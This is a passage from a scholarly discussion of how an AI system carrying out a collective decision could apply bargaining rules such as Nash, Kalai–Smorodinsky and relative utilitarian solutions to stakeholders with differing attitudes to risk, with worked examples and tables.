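With four or more people, several points can have the required property. Safra and Samet take each person's lowest number among these points when the points lie beyond the feasible set, and her highest when they fall inside it. They prove that the sequence still leads to an efficient agreement. They also mention a second extension with a different construction, so rankings alone do not determine a unique rule. Even for three people, there are infinitely many ordinally invariant rules, according to *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*. None of them satisfies all of Nash's other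 three axioms, but *Nash bargaining in ordinal environments* proves that the Shapley–Shubik solution is the only one for three people that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A designer could apply these rules to policies with uncertain consequences. Dana would rank the policies by expected utility and Eli by Buchak's theory, and the rule would need only their rankings and that of at least one other stakeholder. The rules can include anyone whose preferences over policies can be represented by a continuous utility function. They exclude people with incomplete preferences and, in general, people who give one value absolute priority. They also require a continuous range of policies, so that the AI can adjust one person's position while holding the others fixed. For a finite list of agreements, Radzvilas (2017) proposes a rule that balances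 the bargainers' relative gains as measured by their rankings.

The drawback is that strength of preference no longer affects the outcome. Suppose three expected utility maximisers divide a budget. Two have utility equal to their share, and the third's utility is her share raised to the power 0.1, so she gets most of what she wants from a small amount. Nash's rule gives her less than 5 per cent of the budget, but the Shapley–Shubik solution gives her a third.

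### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives both bargainers the same fraction of the most they could gain. If a man and a woman share a pie, and he can eat at most half of it while she could eat it all, the solution gives him a third and her two thirds, whereas Nash's would split it evenly. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom, under which a bargainer must not end up with less if she could now get more than before at every level of utility the other might demand.

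Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson restated this solution too in terms of preferences. In their version, an agreement is the solution if the same probability $p$ makes each person indifferent between the agreement and a lottery that gives her own best outcome with probability $p$ and disagreement otherwise. *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions* (Houba, Tieman and Brinksma, 1996) applies this version to people who weight probabilities. For A and B's indivisible prize, the solution is a fair coin toss, whatever their weighting functions.

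When Ann divides a pie with someone whose utility equals his slice, her slice must be $p$ and his must be $r(p)$. Since the slices use up the pie,

$$p + r(p) = 1.$$

The left side rises continuously from 0 to 2 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so there is exactly one solution for any continuous weighting function. It exists even for bargainers who have no ordinal Nash solution with Ann:

| Ann's opponent | $r(p)$ | His or her share, Kalai–Smorodinsky | His or her share, ordinal Nash |
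|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | $p^2$ | 38% | 33% |
| Fay | $p/(2-p)$ | 41% | 33% |
| Gus | $0.9p + 0.1p^{11}$ | 47% | no solution |
| Someone infinitely averse to small risks | $1-\sqrt{1-p}$ | 38% | no solution |

The ordinal Nash solution depends heavily on people's attitudes to a small risk of losing everything, whereas this one depends on their attitudes to a moderate chance of getting everything. Gus is nearly an expected utility maximiser when the chances are moderate, so he gets nearly half. The definition also extends easily to larger groups. If Ann, Carl and Fay divide a pie, $p$ is about 0.47, and they get 47, 22 and 31 per cent respectively.

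The rule still excludes people who judge gambles by their worst outcome. Such a person prefers any sure slice to any gamble that might leave her with nothing, so no $p$ makes her indifferent between a partial slice and the gamble.

Designers also have to choose between this version and one that uses a theory's own utility scale. Köbberling and Peters take the second approach in *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems*, and simple cases show why the two kinds of caution can have opposite effects under this approach. On Buchak's scale, A and B get the same fraction of their greatest gain when $p = (1-p)^2$, which gives B a 62 per cent chance of the prize. Because B discounts chances, he needs a larger one to reach the same fraction as A. Ben gets only 38 per cent of the pie, because with his square-root utility a small slice already gives him a large fraction of his greatest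 gain. Carl gets half the pie under this approach, because weights on probabilities don't affect the value of a sure slice. So the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, like Nash's formula, doesn't settle which scale to use for Carl.

Köbberling and Peters say their results generalise to more than two bargainers if the feasible sets are comprehensive, meaning the group can always lower one person's utility without changing anyone else's. Relying on this condition can be wasteful. Suppose one policy is ideal for Ann and Ben and worthless to Carl, and another is ideal for Ben and Carl and worthless to Ann. If all three maximise expected utility, a coin toss between the policies gives Ann and Carl half of their greatest gain and Ben all of his. To equalise the fractions, the AI would have to destroy half of Ben's gain without helping anyone. A sensible designer would let Ben keep it, but would then need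 another rule for distributing such surpluses when several people compete for them.

### A mediator who knows only directions

In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) consider a mediator who cannot observe utilities. Each proposal is a list of numbers, such as the amounts to invest in different stocks, and the mediator learns only the direction in which each person would most like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can estimate these directions by asking people which of two proposals they prefer.

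Gupta and colleagues prove that no procedure based only on such directions can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An increasing function can change one person's utilities by different amounts while keeping their order. She still wants to move in the same direction from every proposal, so the mediator receives the same answers and must reach the same agreement, even though the function can change which agreements are the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

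In one example, a proposal is a number $x$ between 0 and 1. One person wants 0 and has a cost of $x^2$, the other wants 1 and has a cost of $(x-1)^2$, and disagreement costs each of them 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both at $x = 0.5$. If the first person's cost is $x^4$ instead, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62, even though the first person still prefers smaller values of $x$ and the second still prefers larger ones.

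Simply adding the directions does not work, because in this example they cancel out at every proposal between 0 and 1, and the mediator never leaves the starting point. Gupta and colleagues therefore give more weight to people who are further from their favourite proposal. If $x_i^*$ is person $i$'s favourite and $g_i(x)$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction she prefers, the mediator moves from $x$ to

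$$x + \alpha \sum_i \lVert x - x_i^* \rVert\, g_i(x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In the example, the process ends at 0.5 with either cost function. Under suitable assumptions, including smooth and strongly convex costs, it always converges to an efficient agreement, and every increasing change of utilities leaves the result the same.

This rule avoids Shapley's impossibility result because it uses distances between proposals as well as rankings. But those distances depend on how the designer describes the proposals, so the rule replaces an arbitrary choice of utility scale with an arbitrary choice of scale for the options. If one stakeholder wants to spend $1 million on a project and another wants to spend $100 million, the rule selects $50.5 million when the designer measures budgets in dollars and $10 million when the designer uses a logarithmic scale.

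The rule also does not use the disagreement point once the process begins. If the first person's cost from disagreement in the first example were only 0.2, the process would still end at 0.5, where her cost is 0.25, so she would do better without a deal.

Some people who do not maximise expected utility still meet the rule's conditions. Gupta and colleagues tested the rule on simulated investors who like a high average return and dislike variance, preferences that are generally incompatible with expected utility. They ran 100 scenarios with ten investors and estimated directions from comparisons. Even when the mediator made far fewer comparisons than there were stocks, its median result was closer to the exact solution than the starting portfolio was.

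Eli does not meet the conditions. If the AI may randomise, a proposal is the probability $q$ of the risky policy. Dana wants $q = 1$ and Eli wants $q = 0$, so their pulls balance at $q = 0.5$. But Eli values that lottery at only 2.6, the safe policy at 4 and the risky policy at 2.5. He likes $q = 0.8$ least, and above it he prefers to move towards the risky policy. If the mediator starts below 0.8, the process ends at 0.5, and if it starts above, the AI carries out the risky policy. Someone who follows the maxmin rule can cause a different problem. The probability function that gives her the lowest expected utility may change abruptly at a proposal, which may leave her with no well-defined direction there.

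### Incomplete preferences and sets of agreements

A person with incomplete preferences may have no favourite direction, no complete ranking of policies, and no exact probability of getting the best outcome that she considers just as good as a given agreement. The natural response is to apply a rule to each utility function that fits her preferences and return all the results.

Take B again, who receives a consolation prize whenever A wins. If it is worth a fraction $c$ of the main prize to him, Nash's formula gives A the main prize with probability

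$$\frac{1}{2(1-c)}.$$

One of his utility functions gives $c$ a utility of 1/4, and the other gives it 1/2. If every value in between also fits his preferences, the set-valued answer is that A should win with a probability between 2/3 and 1.

This accurately represents what B's preferences imply, and it excludes every agreement that gives A less than a 2/3 chance of winning. But the AI still has to choose one of the remaining agreements, and A and B rank them in opposite orders because B prefers the main prize to the consolation prize under all his utility functions. If the designer lets B choose, A wins with probability 2/3. If A chooses, she wins for certain. They need another bargain to settle which agreement to use, and B's uncertain valuation of the consolation prize affects that bargain too.

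With only a few policies, the designer must also choose between E-admissibility and the more permissive maximality, now applied to Nash products. E-admissibility excludes a policy that comes second on every utility function, although it may be the compromise people want. Maximality can keep such a policy, but the resulting set is larger. The set tends to grow as more stakeholders with incomplete preferences join, since the designer must consider every combination of their utility functions.

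The disagreement point causes a further difficulty. Suppose that, compared with disagreement, an agreement gives someone a gain of 3 on one function and a loss of 1 on another. If the rule allows only agreements that are better on every function, one such person could block almost every agreement. If an improvement on a single function is enough, the rule may select an agreement that she does not prefer to disagreement.

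### Dividing the resources

Stakeholders can sometimes avoid a joint decision by dividing the resources and letting each person use a share. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this idea for a donor who is unsure which of two moral theories to accept, one favouring deworming programmes and the other soup kitchens. Each theory's representative receives a share of the donor's fortune in proportion to her confidence in that theory. The representatives may make deals, but if they have nothing to gain from one, each spends its share as it likes.

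Dividing the resources and letting each person decide how to use their share requires no utilities when there are no deals to make. If an AI's computing time is divisible, Dana can have it pursue risky projects with her half while Eli has it pursue safe ones with his. Someone with incomplete preferences can use her share for any option she finds acceptable, and someone who gives absolute priority to one value can devote her whole share to it.

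If theories can make deals, we again need a bargaining rule to choose among them. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, one theory favours more births and the other fewer. If each spends half the fortune on its own cause, the effects cancel out, but both would value giving the money to a malaria charity. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule to choose the deal, which gives everything to malaria. But in their example, either theory would still benefit from a deal that gave up to 23 per cent to the other's cause and the rest to malaria. Because the case is symmetric, the deal that treats both theories equally is an obvious choice, but in less symmetric cases we would again have to measure the theories' gains.

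Attitudes to risk can create conflicts of the same kind. If Dana and Eli care about the total result and not only their own shares, Eli may spend his half on insurance against Dana's gambles. They could then waste much of the budget on bets and hedges that cancel out.

Some risks cannot be divided. Suppose Dana and Eli both give the present situation a utility of 100. An AI could carry out a project with a 99 per cent chance of raising both utilities to 102 and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, which has utility 0 for both.

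- Dana values the project at $0.99 \times 102 = 100.98$ and wants to go ahead.
- Eli, with $r(p) = p^2$, values it at $0.9801 \times 102 = 99.97$ and does not.

Dividing the resources equally does not determine whether people have a right to take risks that also fall on others, or a right to be free of such risks. If Dana can pay for the project with her half, Eli faces the same 1 per cent risk as she does, but if he can veto it, she cannot use her share as she wishes. With many stakeholders, the boldest would decide if anyone could go ahead alone, and the most cautious would decide if anyone could veto.

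For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest lottery tickets: each representative has a chance of making the decision, and they bargain before the draw. Without their assumption that the representatives maximise expected utility, the proposal can favour one side. If a fair coin decides who chooses, there is a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 50 per cent chance that things stay as they are and a 49.5 per cent chance of success. Eli values this lottery at

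$$0.995^2 \times 100 + 0.495^2 \times 2 \approx 99.49,$$

which is less than the 99.97 he assigns to carrying out the project for certain. Dana also prefers the certain project to the coin toss, but she prefers the coin toss to leaving things as they are. The only efficient deal that both prefer to the draw is therefore to carry out the project. Eli gives in completely because he dislikes the procedure that was supposed to protect him. This result depends only on how the two of them rank the options, so changing Eli's utility scale would not help him.

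### Disagreement about which rule is fair

The rules give different answers even in the simplest cases. Here are the results for Carl's pie with Ann and B's contest with A:

| Rule | Carl's share of the pie | B's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's formula on Buchak's scale | 50% | 67% |
| Ordinal Nash solution | 33% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky on Buchak's scale | 50% | 62% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky from preferences | 38% | 50% |
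| Direction-based rule | 50% | 50% |
| Equal shares or lottery tickets | 50% | 50% |

Stakeholders may reasonably disagree about which of these rules is fair. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) study how such disagreements affect AI systems trained separately by different people, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In one of their games, two agents benefit only if they choose the same action, but they prefer different actions. One action gives the larger total payoff and the other gives more equal payoffs, while a coin toss between them maximises the Nash product. Agents trained on different ideas of fairness often failed to cooperate, although each aimed for an outcome that would have benefited both.

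Agents that could switch between several ideas of fairness did better, and in that game they failed to coordinate only if they had no such idea in common. But others could exploit their flexibility. An agent willing to follow either of two rules ended up following the one its inflexible partner insisted on. Similarly, if Carl would accept any rule in the table and Ann only the ordinal Nash solution, Carl would get a third of the pie.

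A designer who imposes one rule on everybody avoids this kind of deadlock, but she has to justify the rule to the people who would do better under another. Letting the stakeholders bargain over the rule would not help much, because Ann and Carl can work out what each rule would give them, so they would be bargaining over the pie again. They could instead commit to a rule before they know which decisions it will govern. But Carl already knows that he is cautious, and he can expect to lose under any rule that measures his gains by the risks he would take.

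## Whether the AI that carries out the bargain must maximise expected utility

Nash's rule assumes that each bargainer maximises expected utility, but not that whoever carries out the bargain does. An AI that followed the rule would not maximise expected utility, even if every stakeholder did.

Return to A and B's contest for an indivisible item, and suppose that both of them maximise expected utility.

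| What the AI does | Utility to A | Utility to B | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the item to A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the item to B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin for it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The rule ranks the toss above both of its results, just as it ranked a coin toss for James's charitable budget above giving all of it to either cause. Peitler argues that no rational arbitrator could do this. If the arbitrator had a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, the utility of the toss would be the average of the two results' utilities, which can't exceed both of them.

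*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives the contradiction from independence. Tossing the coin and giving the item to A have the same result if the coin favours A, and differ only if it favours B. An arbitrator who prefers the toss to giving A the item must therefore prefer giving it to B over giving it to A. But she also prefers the toss to giving B the item, so by the same reasoning she must prefer giving it to A over giving it to B.

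The proof uses only symmetry and efficiency, so it also applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The ordinal Nash solution selects the toss too, so a designer who adopts it to accommodate stakeholders like Eli still has an AI that violates independence.

### After the coin lands

Suppose the coin favours A, but the AI has not yet handed over the item. If it applies Nash's rule again, giving the item to A still has a product of 0 and a new toss still has a product of 0.25. So it tosses again, and it will keep doing so whoever wins. Nobody ever gets the item, just as if there had been no agreement. If each toss carries a 1 per cent risk of destroying the item, the item has only an even chance of surviving 69 tosses.

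Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways of choosing over time in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. A myopic AI does whatever looks best at each moment, so it keeps tossing. A sophisticated AI predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. It knows it would ignore the result of a toss, so it gives the item to A or B directly, unless it can find a device that releases the item to the winner automatically. A resolute AI chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it, so it tosses once and gives the item to the winner.

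The resolute AI seems to behave sensibly, since B has had his chance. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends the general idea that a risk someone has already borne can still affect what she should choose now. Endless tossing results from assuming that only what can still happen is relevant.

Designers can also prevent a second toss within bargaining theory by letting the first toss change the disagreement point. Once A has won, she gets the item unless she agrees to something else, so the disagreement point becomes $(1,0)$. A new toss would make A worse off, so the AI has no reason to hold one.

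### Is a fair chance worth anything?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the expected utility axioms, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights, the toss and both of its results have the same value.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to applying independence to society. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recount his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or choose the recipient at random. Independence implies that these policies are equally good, but many people think randomising is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

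Bradley and Stefánsson defend this preference by arguing that chances can have value in themselves. If a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, two 50% chances are worth more than one certainty and one zero chance. They think valuing chances this way is permissible but not required.

Epstein and Segal report that Harsanyi replied in 1975, arguing that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Peitler illustrates the danger with a case in which the only randomising device destroys the item with probability $c$, and otherwise gives it to A or B with equal probability. Each person's chance is $(1-c)/2$, so the Nash product is positive whenever $c$ is below 1. An AI that follows Nash's rule would therefore accept a 99 per cent risk of destroying the item rather than give it to A or B outright.

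That is a serious objection to Nash's rule, but Diamond need not value a fair chance so highly. Epstein and Segal replace independence for society with two axioms. If two lotteries are equally good for society, mixing them in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3 must be as good as mixing them in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3, and likewise for any other proportions. And if some individuals prefer the first lottery while others prefer the second, an even mixture must be better than either. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these axioms hold exactly when social welfare is a quadratic function of individual utilities with certain properties. One such function is

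$$u_1 + u_2 + u_1u_2.$$

This function gives a value of 1 to handing the item directly to A or B, and 1.25 to a fair toss. The AI would use Peitler's device only if the risk of destroying the item were below about 17 per cent. Apart from a constant, the function is the Nash product with each person's disagreement utility set at −1 instead of 0. Nash's rule is so extreme in this example because handing the item directly to one person leaves the other with no gain over disagreement, which makes the product 0.

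Peitler thinks it is a mistake to sacrifice even a little for the sake of a lottery. He suggests three other reasons why the toss appeals to us. People may care about the procedure, in which case losing a public toss is better for B than losing without one. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from choosing her favourite. To set these reasons aside, he asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who randomises in secret, among people who care only about who gets the item.

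A secret toss seems less valuable than a public one. But designers cannot assume that an AI is unbiased or that stakeholders don't care about the procedure, so they have good reasons to use public lotteries even if they accept Peitler's argument. Those reasons don't support Nash's rule in particular, because the rule would favour a secret toss as strongly as a public one.

### Scaling utilities and adding them

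Peitler's own proposal is the relative utilitarian solution. It sets each person's utility at 0 for disagreement and 1 for the best feasible outcome, and chooses whatever has the largest sum:

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i - d_i}{m_i - d_i},$$

where $m_i$ is person $i$'s highest feasible utility. Only agreements that leave nobody worse off than disagreement are eligible.

Peitler's proof uses two axioms about randomising. The first, no benefit of randomisation, requires that an agreement chosen when lotteries are unavailable is still among those chosen when they are available. Nash's rule violates this in Peitler's earlier example, where a coin toss between two tied agreements has a higher product than either. The second, convexity, requires that if two agreements are both chosen when lotteries are available, every lottery between them is chosen too.

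He adds efficiency, invariance to the scale of utility, a weak form of symmetry, and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives that applies only if removing agreements leaves each person's best feasible outcome unchanged. Here is the proof for two people:

1. Take a problem without lotteries in which the efficient agreements are $(1,x)$ and $(x,1)$ and the set of feasible pairs is symmetric. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution contains both.
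2. Now allow lotteries. Both agreements remain in the solution, and by convexity so does every lottery between them. These are all the feasible points at which the utilities add up to $1+x$.
3. Scale any other problem so that each person's best outcome is 1, and call its largest sum $1+x$. All its agreements belong to the problem in step 2, and each person's best outcome is the same, so the solution consists of the agreements with the largest sum.

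Peitler and Schlag reach the same solution from axioms about a social planner. The planner must satisfy the expected utility axioms, respect unanimous preferences and treat individuals alike. Her ranking of the feasible options must also not depend on anyone's preferences over infeasible ones, and removing an option must not change how she ranks the rest. No planner can satisfy all five conditions, so Peitler and Schlag apply the last one only if each person finds the removed option exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options.

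Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the planner maximises a weighted sum of people's scaled utilities. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag consider options that are each best for one person and worst for everyone else. A planner who treats people alike must be indifferent between these options, so the weights must be equal.

The solution lets the AI maximise expected utility within a single decision, but it loses much of what made bargaining attractive. When Ann and Ben divide the pie, the sum $x + \sqrt{1-x}$ is largest at $x = 3/4$, so Ben gets a quarter instead of the third that Nash's rule gives him. If both valued pie in proportion to its size, every division that used up the whole pie would have the same sum, including giving it all to one of them.

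The drawback is clearer for Lloyd's proposal, which he argued for by citing the need to find attractive compromises. Suppose 51 stakeholders favour one policy and 49 favour another. Each policy is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to everyone else, disagreement is worth 0 to everyone, and a compromise is worth 0.5 to everyone. The utilities sum to 51 under the majority's policy and 50 under the compromise, so the relative utilitarian solution selects the majority's policy and the minority gets nothing. Nash's rule selects the compromise over either group's policy.

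Nor does the solution guarantee consistency over time. The scale depends on each person's best feasible outcome, so it can change when an option disappears. Suppose an AI must choose among three policies, with disagreement worth 0 to both people:

| Policy | First person | Second person | Sum if all three are feasible | Sum without Z | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 65 | 1.15 | **1.65** | **3,250** |
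| Y | 20 | 100 | **1.20** | 1.40 | 2,000 |
| Z | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | infeasible | 0 |

The AI plans to carry out Y. If Z then becomes infeasible, it switches to X, although it would not have chosen Z anyway. Nash's rule selects X in both cases because it satisfies the full version of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Peitler and Schlag have a second rule that avoids such switches. It scales utilities by the best and worst of all conceivable outcomes in a setting, not just the feasible ones, and they recommend it for policymakers who decide on policies one after another. But designers would have to say which outcomes are conceivable, and if a stakeholder could imagine a wonderful enough outcome for herself, all realistic outcomes would count for little on her scale.

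### Stakeholders who reject expected utility

Both defences of the relative utilitarian solution assume that the stakeholders maximise expected utility. Without that assumption, adding scaled utilities doesn't make the AI an expected utility maximiser. If B follows Buchak's theory with $r(q) = q^2$, and A gets the item with probability $p$, the sum on Buchak's scale is

$$p + (1-p)^2.$$

The sum is 1 if either person gets the item for certain but only 0.75 if they toss a fair coin for it, so the AI would accept a somewhat worse outcome to avoid tossing a coin between two options it ranks equally. If B is risk-inclined, with $r(q) = \sqrt{q}$, the sum is largest when A has a 75 per cent chance of the item, and the AI again ranks this lottery above both of its possible results.

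No other way of combining preferences can remove the conflict entirely. Suppose every stakeholder takes the sure million in Allais's first choice and the 10 per cent chance of five million in the second. An AI that follows their preferences whenever they all agree must make both choices too, which no expected utility maximiser can do. So designers who include such stakeholders cannot require both that the AI always maximises expected utility and that it always respects unanimous preferences. If stakeholders have a say because the AI acts on their behalf, it is hard to see why it should overrule all of them to satisfy independence.

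### Whose attitude to risk governs later choices

Respecting everyone's preferences is harder when those preferences change as events unfold. Suppose Dana and Eli are considering a two-stage project. Dana maximises expected utility, and Eli follows Buchak's theory with $r(p) = p^2$. The first stage has a 50 per cent chance of success, which is worth 10 to each of them and ends the project. If it fails, the AI must choose between a safe option worth 4 and a risky one with an even chance of 10 or 0.

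| Choice if the first stage fails | Dana, at the start | Eli, at the start | Dana, after failure | Eli, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky | 7.5 | 5.625 | 5 | 2.5 |

At the start, the safe plan guarantees Eli 4 and gives him an even chance of 6 more, which is worth $4 + 0.25 \times 6 = 5.5$ to him. The risky plan gives him a 75 per cent chance of 10, which is worth 5.625 to him. Eli therefore prefers the risky plan, as does Dana. If the first stage fails, however, Eli prefers the safe option.

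If the AI bargains afresh at this point, it faces the choice between a safe and a risky policy from Dana and Eli's earlier bargain. Nash's formula on Buchak's scale and the ordinal Nash solution both select the safe policy, so the AI would abandon a plan that both Dana and Eli preferred. If they foresee this, each begins with a prospect that he or she considers worse than the one they could have had.

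A binding agreement at the outset solves this problem. If the first stage fails, the AI takes a gamble that Eli no longer wants, but he can't complain that it ignored his attitude to risk, since he used that attitude to choose the plan. An AI that always maximised expected utility would do what Dana prefers even when Eli had never agreed to it. For example, if success in the first stage were worth only 4, Eli would prefer the safe option both at the start and after failure, but the AI would still gamble.

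But an agreement can bind the AI only in the situations it covers. Over several decades, an AI will encounter options that nobody considered at the outset, and people who took no part in the agreement will be born. A general instruction for such cases has to include some attitude to risk. If the AI consults stakeholders again instead, it needs a way to tell whether Eli has changed his mind about risk or is applying the same view after a failure. It should probably respect a change of mind, but if it also yields to him when his view is the same, Dana and Eli lose the benefit of the agreement.

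### Must an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

An AI that tosses coins forever is easy to exploit, because the owner of the only coin can charge for each toss. This seems to support the argument that developers will put great effort into making advanced AI competent, so it will avoid exploitation and therefore maximise expected utility.

Bales gives several reasons to doubt this. Nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a sure loss. The closest argument shows only that someone might pay a fixed price, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. Successful institutions can also be exploitable. Majority votes on a company's board can favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, yet companies still use them despite fierce competition. Exploitable preferences also do harm only if someone can exploit them. Fraud and threats work just as well against expected utility maximisers, so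 developers might do better to focus on preventing those.

An AI that carries out a bargain resembles the company's board, because it combines the preferences of people who disagree. Bales's weaker conclusion seems right for such an AI: its developers will have reason to remove exploitable behaviour in the situations it is likely to meet, but this need not make it maximise expected utility everywhere. They can stop the endless tossing by having the AI abide by the first result.

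Bales also points out that any behaviour maximises expected utility if we are free to choose the utility function. Suppose the AI assigns utility 1 to either A or B getting the item after a fair toss, and utility 0 to either getting it without one. The AI then strictly prefers one toss to none, has no reason to pay for a second, and satisfies independence. Requiring the AI to maximise expected utility therefore rules out very little, unless designers also decide whether an outcome can include the way someone got the item.
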